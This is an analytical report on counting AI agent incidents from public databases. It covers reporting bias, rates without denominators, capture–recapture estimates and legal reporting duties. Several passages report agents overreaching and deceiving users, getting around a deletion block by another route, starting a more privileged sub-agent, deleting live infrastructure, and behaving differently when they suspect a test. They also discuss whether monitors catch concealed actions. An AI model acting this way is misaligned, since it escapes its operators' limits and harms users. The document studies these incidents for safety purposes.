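Only the company that runs an agent can search its transcripts. Everyone else relies mainly on public collections of incidents, which contain only the cases that somebody noticed and published. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three of the largest collections and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

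Agents account for a small part of these collections, which cover every kind of AI. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, placed 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those 11 involved criminals using AI for phishing or ransomware.

### How the collections gather cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database through a web form, usually by linking to a news story, and editors review it before publishing it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred.

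The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository works in a similar way but also accepts controversies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the example of an entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images. Whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition.

The OECD's monitor automatically groups news stories that seem to cover the same event and labels each group an incident or a hazard. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore had to screen its records for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed. After screening and merging, 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents came from the OECD's monitor alone.

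METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In June 2026 it listed 44 cases, of which 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. A language model grades each case on two scales. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deception as the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Each scale has four tiers, which depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 cases, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

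METR doesn't claim that its list of 44 incidents is complete. Its evaluations found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it included only the most interesting ones. It also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That split mostly reflects how much each company publishes, so it isn't evidence that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models.

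Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases that never reach the news. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and UK AISI funded the project. They searched X for posts in which people shared a screenshot or a link showing what an AI system had done. Their main interest was covert scheming, but they also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. The search narrowed in stages:

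- 3,391,950 posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 matched the keywords and included an image or a link to a chat;
- 183,420 of them passed a quick screen by a language model, which had instructions to keep anything borderline;
- 895 scored at least 5 out of 9 when a stronger model judged the evidence;
- 698 incidents remained after the researchers merged posts about the same event.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5 and a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. A score of 5 means that the evidence is clear but partial, the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about credibility. The scoring seems reasonable, since in a trial on 52 posts the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

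The last collection is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from Cyera, which sells data security and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude to clean and group them, and checked the results by hand. They verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did damage in a company's live systems with no attacker involved. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344. The number of deletions is 65 in the text but 69 in the chart.

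| Collection | Where its cases come from | Size | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mainly news stories | About 1,700 | September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, including controversies | 905 | May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Automated grouping of news stories, including hazards | About 18,700 | 2026 |
| METR | Its own evaluations and companies' disclosures | 44 | June 2026 |
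| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Transcripts that people posted on X | 698 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Halamish and Tokarev (Cyera) | Other databases, forums and the press | 344, of which 188 without an attacker | September 2023 to May 2026 |

The figure for the AI Incident Database is approximate because it comes from the highest incident number on the database's home page. The OECD's figure is the total it displays for incidents and hazards together.

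Adding these numbers up would count some incidents more than once. Cyera's researchers drew partly on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's data, and both they and Shaffer Shane and colleagues include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business that occurred after an internal agent decided to delete and recreate part of a live environment. Single OECD entries can also cover many incidents. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the entire study of 698 incidents, and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 cases that the same think tank recorded in July.

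### Numerators without denominators

None of these counts is a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions the cases came from. The three factors that Mengesha and colleagues separate multiply to give the number of entries that a database gains in a month:

entries = exposure × incident rate × reporting fraction

where the reporting fraction is the share of incidents that end up in the database. Suppose that 1% of the invented fleet's 1,000 monthly incidents reach a public database, which makes 10 entries. If a later month has 20 entries, any of the following could be the reason:

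| What changed | Sessions | Incident rate | Reporting fraction | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 20 |
| More attention, or a wider search | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 20 |
| A less reliable agent | 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1% | 20 |
| More use, more attention and a safer agent | 20 million | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 20 |

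In the last row the agent has half as many incidents per session as before, and the number of entries still doubles.

After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton, a database editor, read the local press and worked backward in time. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The videos existed, but the cluster appeared in the database in mid-2026 because Atherton looked for it. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also enter the database months after they happen. In February 2026, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails despite orders to stop, but the incident was added only between May and July.

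The X study found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in its first month to 319 in its last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing attention. The number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so general discussion of AI going wrong can't easily explain the whole increase.

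The increase could still be due to more use. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, came out during those months, as did new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If people ran five times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, the incident rate per session could have stayed the same. People may also have become more likely to post screenshots, which the study requires as evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say they would need the total number of interactions to measure how prone models are to scheme.

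The think tank has kept counting under the name Loss of Control Observatory, and its July 2026 figure led to headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the counts as 158 in June and 306 in July. But the earlier study had found 319 in the month to March 12. If the method stayed the same, the count had halved by June and then rose almost to its earlier level in July, so whether July looks alarming depends on which month it is compared with.

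Halamish and Tokarev also infer too much from a rise in incidents. They found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a jump from December, when businesses were adopting coding agents that work unattended. They attribute the rise to the agents' growing autonomy. That may be right, but over the same months there were also many more agents, more sessions per agent and more journalists interested in the subject. Their data can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of autonomy.

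### Which incidents get recorded

The best figures on who supplies the news-based databases come from Agarwal and Nene, who examined them in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. The eight most common news sources, led by the *Guardian*, were all British or American. In AIAAIC, 47% of entries concerned the United States alone, compared with 6% for China and 2% for India. Tesla, Facebook and Google were the most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database, with 103 incidents in total.

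Some of this reflects exposure rather than bias. The United States uses a lot of AI, and Facebook and Google have billions of users, so they should have more incidents than a small country or a small firm even if every incident were recorded. Testing for bias would require comparing each country's share of the entries with its share of AI use, which the databases don't record. The Kosovo search is better evidence of bias because it shows what turned up in one small country once somebody read the local press.

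Dramatic incidents are also more likely to make the news. A death or a humiliated celebrity gets covered, but an agent overwriting a configuration file usually doesn't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of their cases, although it accepts near harms and many of the cases would presumably qualify. Their own cases came from X, which probably overrepresents coding agents because many of its users are programmers and AI enthusiasts. Employees also often can't post transcripts of their company's work. Halamish and Tokarev expect their collection to undercount damage that leaves no trace.

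Companies rarely fill the gaps in public incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from developers and deployers. The aim was to get technical detail, but Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of the incidents added since.

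The companies may know of far more cases than the 44 that METR had. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios story that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. Many of these may be trivial, and an episode under examination isn't a confirmed incident.

### An index of incidents and an index of usage

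The OECD notes that AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. AI news could grow because of a stock market boom or a new law, so this share shows how journalists divide their attention rather than how reliable AI is.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) is a more serious attempt. People from insurers, universities and AI companies wrote this report on insurance for AI agents. They wanted the AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle-mile, but the available data measure very different things. They gave up on an absolute rate and asked only whether problems or usage had grown faster between 2023 and 2025.

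Their incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI or the most advanced models;
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices received under the EU's Digital Services Act, content that OpenAI moderated on its own initiative, and reports to an American centre for missing and exploited children;
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine banned accounts and reports to the same centre;
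- lawsuits about generative AI, from a George Washington University database (173 cases after filtering).

The usage index combines five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed across providers, and companies' spending on model APIs. The index counts API spending twice to offset the weight of consumer products.

Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 and averaged them. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. That is growth of about 100% a year for incidents and 350% for usage, so each year incidents multiplied by about 2 and usage by about 4.5. Over two years, the ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell to

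(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

or about 20% of its 2023 level. The unrounded indices give 19.6%.

They then checked whether the result depended on any one series by recalculating the ratio without each one. It ranged from 11.2% without ChatGPT's users to 30.9% without the AI Incident Database. Leaving out every possible pair gave 36 more versions, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 total. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. Its incident index rose to nearly 146 times its starting value because the remaining company disclosures have little or no data for 2023.

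These tests show that the fall doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect an error that most of the series share. The indices measure the incident rate multiplied by the fraction of incidents reported. If the share of problems that public records caught fell by 80% between 2023 and 2025, the ratio would fall to 20% with no improvement in the technology. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, because failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

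Editors' limited time may also keep the count low. The AI Incident Database grew by about 30 incidents a month between May 2024 and March 2025, and by about 50 a month between May and July 2026. When a handful of people do most of the work, entries can't keep pace with usage that more than quadruples every year, regardless of how many incidents occur.

The company disclosures have a different problem. They record enforcement, so a company that hires more moderators will ban more accounts. In 2024 one policy change, the removal of shared ChatGPT links that search engines could find, accounted for over 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative actions, and Trout and colleagues had to exclude it. They argue that their result is conservative because counting prevented harms inflates the incident index. That argument works only if prevented harms make up a growing share of the total, because inflation by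 a constant proportion cancels out once a series is set to 1 in its first year.

One comparison avoids some of these difficulties by taking both figures from a single provider. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its starting level. The ratio of incidents in the AI Incident Database to companies' API spending fell much further, to 8.7% of its starting level over two years. That spending grew 25-fold, but the increase may partly reflect costlier models or longer prompts.

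We could learn little about agents from even a perfect version of the index. The incident index combines people's misuse of AI (banned accounts, deepfake scams), harm from chatbots (bad advice, false statements about a person) and legal disputes such as copyright claims. Agents' mishaps are a small part of it. The usage index also mostly reflects people chatting. The ratio could therefore fall if chatbots became safer, even while agents became more dangerous.

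The combined incident rate for agents and chatbots can fall even while agents become more likely to cause an incident. Suppose that a year ago the invented fleet had 1 million sessions a month and 50 incidents, a rate of 1 in 20,000. It now has 10 million sessions a month and 1,000 incidents, so its rate has doubled to 1 in 10,000. Over the same year, an invented chatbot grew from 100 million conversations a month to 450 million, and the number of harmful ones rose from 10,000 to 18,000. Together, incidents rose by 89% and usage by about 355%, close to the growth rates that Trout and colleagues found. The combined rate fell from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 24,000.

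Trout and colleagues share many of these doubts. They call the incident index a very noisy signal, point out that three annual figures can't establish a statistical trend, and describe their conclusion as directional rather than definitive. Their comparison does support the claim that the use of generative AI grew several times faster than the public signs of it going wrong. It doesn't establish that AI became five times safer, or how often agents cause incidents. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of losses, for which the same report has separate evidence.

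### Sound uses of a database

Incident databases are most useful for finding the ways agents fail. Of the 137 incidents that Halamish and Tokarev classify as real-world damage, nearly half involve deleted data or code, and almost all of those happened because a coding agent could run destructive commands without asking for confirmation. The proportion is weak evidence of how often agents delete things, since deletions are easy to notice. But the same missing safeguard appeared at many unrelated companies, so operators have reason enough to check for it.

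Richards and colleagues point out that news stories often lack the technical detail an engineer needs. They mention one exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind a fatal self-driving car crash, but its author could draw on official investigations. Transcripts are a better source of this detail. In one case from X, an agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. In another, an agent restricted to planning reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change files. An engineer can turn both cases into tests by blocking one route to an action and checking whether the agent finds another.

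Some collections also reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several models that mistook a real conversation for a test and changed their behaviour. Laboratory researchers had mostly worried about models recognising real tests.

Structured records make incidents easier to search. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records whether a safeguard existed, whether it held and whether anyone was harmed, so readers can separate near misses from actual harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into standard categories. It also describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

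A database can also set a lower bound on the number of incidents, if its entries are true and don't repeat one another. Because many entries are allegations, a cautious analyst might count only the best-documented ones. In the X study, 30 incidents scored 7 or more, a level that requires strong, verifiable evidence. "At least 30 incidents in five months" is a weaker claim than "698 incidents", but easier to defend. The bound may be far below the true number. If a database held 10 entries from the invented fleet's 10 million sessions, an outsider could conclude only that the rate is at least 1 in a million, a hundredth of the real rate. That still disproves a claim that such incidents never happen, or happen less than once in 10 million sessions.

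Real cases are useful for building scenarios because they show which permissions, mistakes and missing safeguards can occur together. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury. A stranger asked it for a small sum, and it sent about $270,000 worth of tokens, after which the price fell by 60%. Another agent, used for coding, ran one command that deleted a company's live infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work. An operator can replay either sequence with its own systems, although neither case shows how likely such a failure is. For example, a shop whose agent issues refunds could ask how large a refund the agent can approve, how many it could send in an hour, and who would notice first.

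## Estimating the incidents nobody reported

An agent's mistake has to get through six stages before it appears in a public database, and it can drop out at any of them:

1. Detection: somebody notices that something went wrong.
2. Attribution: they work out that an AI agent caused it, and not a colleague or an ordinary software bug.
3. Recording: they write it down, for instance in a support ticket.
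4. Disclosure: somebody tells people outside the organisation.
5. Capture: the database's editors or software find the account.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, applied a similar "filter model", in which some cases drop out at each step of documentation, to American workplace injuries. They found that workers repeatedly risked adverse consequences by trying to complete the steps, and that little or nothing ensured the steps were completed.

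The reporting fraction is the product of the shares of incidents that survive each stage. If half survive each of the six stages, the fraction is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, and the invented fleet's 1,000 monthly incidents produce about 16 entries. Nearly all incidents can therefore go unreported even if no single stage loses an unusually large share. Errors in guessing the shares also compound. The fraction is 1 in 21 at 60% survival per stage and 1 in 244 at 40%, so an analyst who can't tell which rate is right is left with estimates of the total that differ by more than a factor of ten.

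The scope stage excludes some harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both collections define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up gradually is unlikely to appear in them. An agent that made a company's code slightly worse every day for a year might never cause a single event that someone could report.

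Severe incidents may also be more likely to survive each stage, which makes the average recorded incident look worse than the average actual one. Suppose the invented fleet's 999 incidents of $20 each have a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and the one that costs $500,000 has a 90% chance. The database then gains, on average, about four small incidents a month and one large incident every two months. The average cost per entry is about $57,000, more than 100 times the true average of $520 per incident.

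### Reporting fractions in other fields

Nobody has measured what fraction of agent incidents get reported, but researchers in medicine, road safety and workplace safety have checked official counts against more thorough searches.

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). It reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for harmful reactions to medicines, and compared the results with the reports official systems had received. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Most serious reactions also went unreported. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions.

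Reporting can also vary widely among reactions of similar severity. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the Canadian monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

The US government report *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. The estimates of unreported crashes relied on consumer surveys and observation inside cars, according to the Traffic Safety Pulse News article *NHTSA*. The unreported injury crashes were mostly minor or moderate, and crashes known to the police accounted for 81%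 of the total economic cost. An analyst would therefore have to multiply the police count of damage-only crashes by 2.5 to get the true number, but raise the cost of all reported crashes by only 23% to get the true cost. If agent losses follow the same pattern, underreporting will distort estimates of how often incidents happen much more than estimates of their total cost.

Police records can also miss particular groups. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* compared them with hospital records for 2013. The police had recorded 30% of the people injured in public traffic areas (232 of 767), including 61% of the car occupants but only 8% of the cyclists. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* found that the police had recorded one in five of the estimated deaths and one in ten of the injuries on a Pakistani highway.

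There is more than one official record of workplace injuries, and all of them are incomplete. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, cite estimates that the main American survey of employers misses 20–70% of cases compared with workers' compensation claims. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments Made* cites a study that linked the two sources in six states. The compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries that kept people off work, the survey missed almost 340,000, and about 69,000 were in neither.

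Many cases never reach an official system. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to managers or compensation programmes. Their reasons included fear, the time it took, not knowing how to report, distrust of what would follow, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job. In one of the studies, 74% of Michigan workers with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition had not filed a claim, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than a week of work.

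These fractions vary too much to transfer to agents, but they make it plausible that voluntary reports could miss nine incidents in ten. They also give some support to the idea that people report serious harm more reliably. Most of the reasons people don't report would also apply to incidents involving agents. People will rarely fill out a form over a $20 loss, and an employee who gave an agent more access than company policy allows has a good reason not to report what happened.

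### Aviation's offer of immunity

American aviation has tried to remove the fear of punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and dangerous situations, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally doesn't use them to punish anyone, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported the event within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

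Immunity encourages people to report mistakes that no one else saw and to explain why they made them. A pilot can say that they misread a chart, for example, which radar data would never show. It also helps that NASA receives the reports, because people don't have to confess directly to the agency that licenses them.

But the number of reports can't be used as a rate, and NASA warns against doing so. People choose whether to report, and immunity influences that choice. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has more to gain from filing than one who thinks nobody noticed. Several people may report the same event, and a publicity campaign can raise the number of reports without any change in safety. The number of distinct events reported is only a minimum for the number that occurred.

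A similar channel for agents could collect details that transcripts lack, such as why a user approved a destructive command. It would have the same weakness if used to estimate rates.

### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

If two people separately search the same month of sessions for incidents, the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many incidents both missed. A large overlap suggests they missed few. The method is called capture–recapture because biologists developed it to count animals. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) traces it to the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

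Suppose the invented fleet's users report 60 incidents in a month, an audit finds 100, and 12 are in both lists. The audit found 12 of the 60 incidents that users reported, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, then its 100 are a fifth of the total, which must be 500. Writing *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of matches, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 100 / 12 = 500

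This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. It tends to be too high when there are few matches, and it fails completely when there are none. Chapman's version corrects for this:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 61 × 101 / 13 − 1 ≈ 473

The two lists contain 148 distinct incidents (60 + 100 − 12), so about 70% of the incidents in either estimate are missing from both lists. With only 12 matches, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 320 to 750 for the total.

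Gjertsen and colleagues tested the method on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The Labour Inspection Authority had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimated total of 246. The two registers contained 214 distinct deaths, so the estimate implied that 32 were missing from both. The researchers then searched the records of the public compensation office and private insurers, and found 32 more.

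They concluded that the method is highly valid, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 246 deaths in the four registers are a minimum, and 58 of them appeared in only one register, so others were probably in none. Pairing the Labour Inspection Authority's register with the compensation office's gave a higher estimate of 265. The official count missed at least 30% of the deaths, even though the law requires employers to report them.

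Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) used the same method on Swedish workplace injuries in 2013 in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*. The national register listed 70,063 injuries and an insurance company listed 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 99,000 injuries, of which about 16,000 were on neither list. (The paper reports 13,522 missing injuries, which doesn't fit its own lists.) The share missing from both lists was 18.1% for injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, 8.9% for those treated in outpatient clinics and 3.4% for those that led to a hospital stay. It was also higher for workers in precarious jobs (22.6%) than for those in standard ones (15.0%).

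### When the same incidents are easy to find twice

The estimate is reliable only if both lists cover the same sessions over the same period, every entry is a real incident, and the analyst matches the entries correctly. If the analyst overlooked 4 of the 12 matches in the invented example, the first formula would give 750 incidents instead of 500. Session identifiers make agent incidents easier to match than the injuries studied by Kreshpaj and colleagues, who treated a person's reports as one injury if they were dated within seven days of each other.

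Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It means that an incident's presence in one list doesn't change its chance of being in the other. Incidents that are easy to notice usually break this condition, because both users and auditors tend to find them.

The invented fleet actually has 1,000 incidents a month, so the estimate of 500 is only half the truth. Independent lists of 60 and 100 would have had about 6 matches instead of 12. The extra matches could have arisen like this:

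| Kind of incident | True number | Users report | Audit finds | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 33 | 30 | 10 | 99 |
| Inconspicuous | 900 | 27 | 70 | 2 | 945 |
| Both kinds pooled | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 12 | 500 |

The audit finds 30% of the conspicuous incidents but only 8% of the others, which works out to 10% of all incidents. More than half of the users' reports are about conspicuous incidents, so when the analyst uses those reports to check the audit, the analyst estimates that it finds 20% of all incidents.

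Estimating the conspicuous and inconspicuous incidents separately gives a total of 1,044, close to the truth. But an analyst has to know which features make an incident conspicuous, and splitting the data leaves few matches in each group. With three matches among the inconspicuous incidents instead of two, the estimate for that group would fall from 945 to 630. Kreshpaj and colleagues adjusted for sex, age and country of birth, which hardly changed their results, but an analyst can't adjust for a feature that nobody recorded. With a third list, the analyst can estimate some of the dependence between the lists.

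Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If the operator contacts affected users after an audit, those users may not file their own reports. Fewer incidents then appear on both lists than if the lists were independent, and the formula gives a higher total when the overlap is smaller.

Auditing a random sample of sessions reduces the bias toward conspicuous incidents, because a session's chance of selection doesn't depend on how noticeable its incident was. Reviewers may still overlook subtle failures in the transcripts they read. Auditing only the sessions that a monitor flagged is worse, since the monitor will have missed many of the incidents that are hard to see.

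### Staff reports as a check on OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI has said that the monitor on its internal coding agents caught every case that employees reported. In capture–recapture terms, every case on the employees' list is also on the monitor's list, so the number of matches *m* equals *n*₁. The first formula then reduces to *N* = *n*₂, which would mean that the monitor had missed no incidents.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many cases the employees reported. If they reported 5, a monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would have a 5% chance of catching them all. To have the same 5% chance, a monitor would need to catch 86% of such cases if there were 20 reports, and 97% if there were 100.

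More reports would not make the two sources independent. Suppose a monitor on the invented fleet catches all 100 conspicuous incidents and 90 of the 900 inconspicuous ones, while staff report 20 incidents, all conspicuous. Because the monitor has caught everything the staff reported, the formula gives a total of 190, although the true total is 1,000.

OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that the monitor doesn't miss things people notice in their daily work. It provides little evidence about whether the monitor catches actions that an agent conceals or that nobody would recognise as wrong, and the monitor's most severe category is mainly about concealment.

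### Multipliers from surveys and audits

A simpler correction is to divide the number of reports by an estimate of the fraction of incidents that users report. If users report 6% of incidents, the invented fleet's 60 reports imply 60 / 0.06 = 1,000 incidents. The analyst then needs a way to measure that fraction.

One option is to ask a random sample of users whether an agent caused them an incident in the past month, and whether they reported it. Suppose 50 respondents had an incident and 3 of them reported it. That gives the right fraction, 6%, but a sample this small is also consistent with anything from about 1% to 17%, which puts the estimated total between about 360 and 4,800.

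Even finding those 50 people would be difficult. If each user of the invented fleet has 20 sessions a month, only about 1 user in 500 has an incident, so the survey would need 25,000 respondents. If 1% of the rest wrongly remembered an incident, the survey would count about 250 false cases along with the 50 real ones. A survey can also correct only for incidents that users noticed but didn't report, not for those they never noticed.

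An audit of transcripts can find incidents that users didn't notice. In the earlier example, users had reported 12 of the 100 incidents that the audit found, or 12%. If the 60 incidents that users reported are 12% of the total, the estimated total is 60 / 0.12 = 500. This is the same calculation as capture–recapture, and it has the same bias if the audit mostly finds conspicuous incidents.

Borrowing a multiplier from another field is riskier still. Hazell and Shakir's median of 94% unreported would mean multiplying reports by 17, but the middle half of their results would give multipliers from 6 to 50.

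Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more robust than absolute numbers. If the fraction of incidents that get reported stays constant, it cancels out when an analyst compares two months. But Trout and colleagues suspect that this fraction is falling for AI incidents.

### Bounds without assumptions about the missing cases

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, called partial identification. An analyst works out the lowest and highest answers consistent with the data, without assuming that missing cases resemble the observed ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) includes Manski's bounds among the methods suitable for studying AI incident databases.

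For any characteristic of an incident, such as being serious,

overall share = (share among observed cases × fraction observed) + (share among missing cases × fraction missing)

Every term in this formula can be measured or estimated except the share among missing cases, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting that share to 0 and then to 1 gives the bounds.

Suppose 15 of the 148 known incidents in the capture–recapture example were serious and the estimated total of 500 is correct. From the data alone, the overall share of incidents that were serious could be anywhere from 3% (15 in 500), if none of the 352 missing incidents was serious, to 73% (367 in 500), if all of them were.

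If missing incidents are no more likely to be serious than known ones, the serious share can't exceed 15 in 148, and the range narrows to 3–10%. The Swedish injury figures support this assumption, since the more serious injuries were more likely to be in at least one list. The hospital studies of drug reactions support it less, and it would be false for an agent that hides its worst actions.

Bounds on a rate can be wide even when very little data is missing. Suppose a perfect monitor covers 99.9% of the invented fleet's sessions and finds 999 incidents. Anywhere from none to all of the other 10,000 sessions could contain an incident, so the monthly total is between 999 and 10,999, an 11-fold range. The upper figure is implausible for ordinary sessions, but ruling it out requires knowing something about the unmonitored sessions or checking a random sample of them.

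Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts should decline to give an estimate if experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). They treat the lack of an estimate as a finding, because it identifies where better data are needed.

### What companies must report by law

Compulsory reporting could supply some of the missing incidents, but the main AI laws cover only severe events:

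| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | The 2024 text set a start date of August 2, 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
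| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

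The Commission's proposal would postpone the main high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 would have little to apply to until then. Article 55 of the Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

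Almost none of the incidents in the invented fleet's month would qualify. The 999 incidents that cost $20 each are far below every threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fleet's largest loss, $500,000, is a two-thousandth of that amount, and the deletion of PocketOS's database would not have met California's test either. In the EU, the $500,000 loss might count as serious harm to property, but only if the agent were a high-risk system. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and border control, but normally not fixing code or moving meetings.

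The thresholds make sense for a regulator who wants to investigate disasters, but they exclude events common enough to produce a rate, as well as most near misses. The public may also see little of what companies do report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law requires annual summaries starting in 2027, but these will not name the companies.

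### How much more to report

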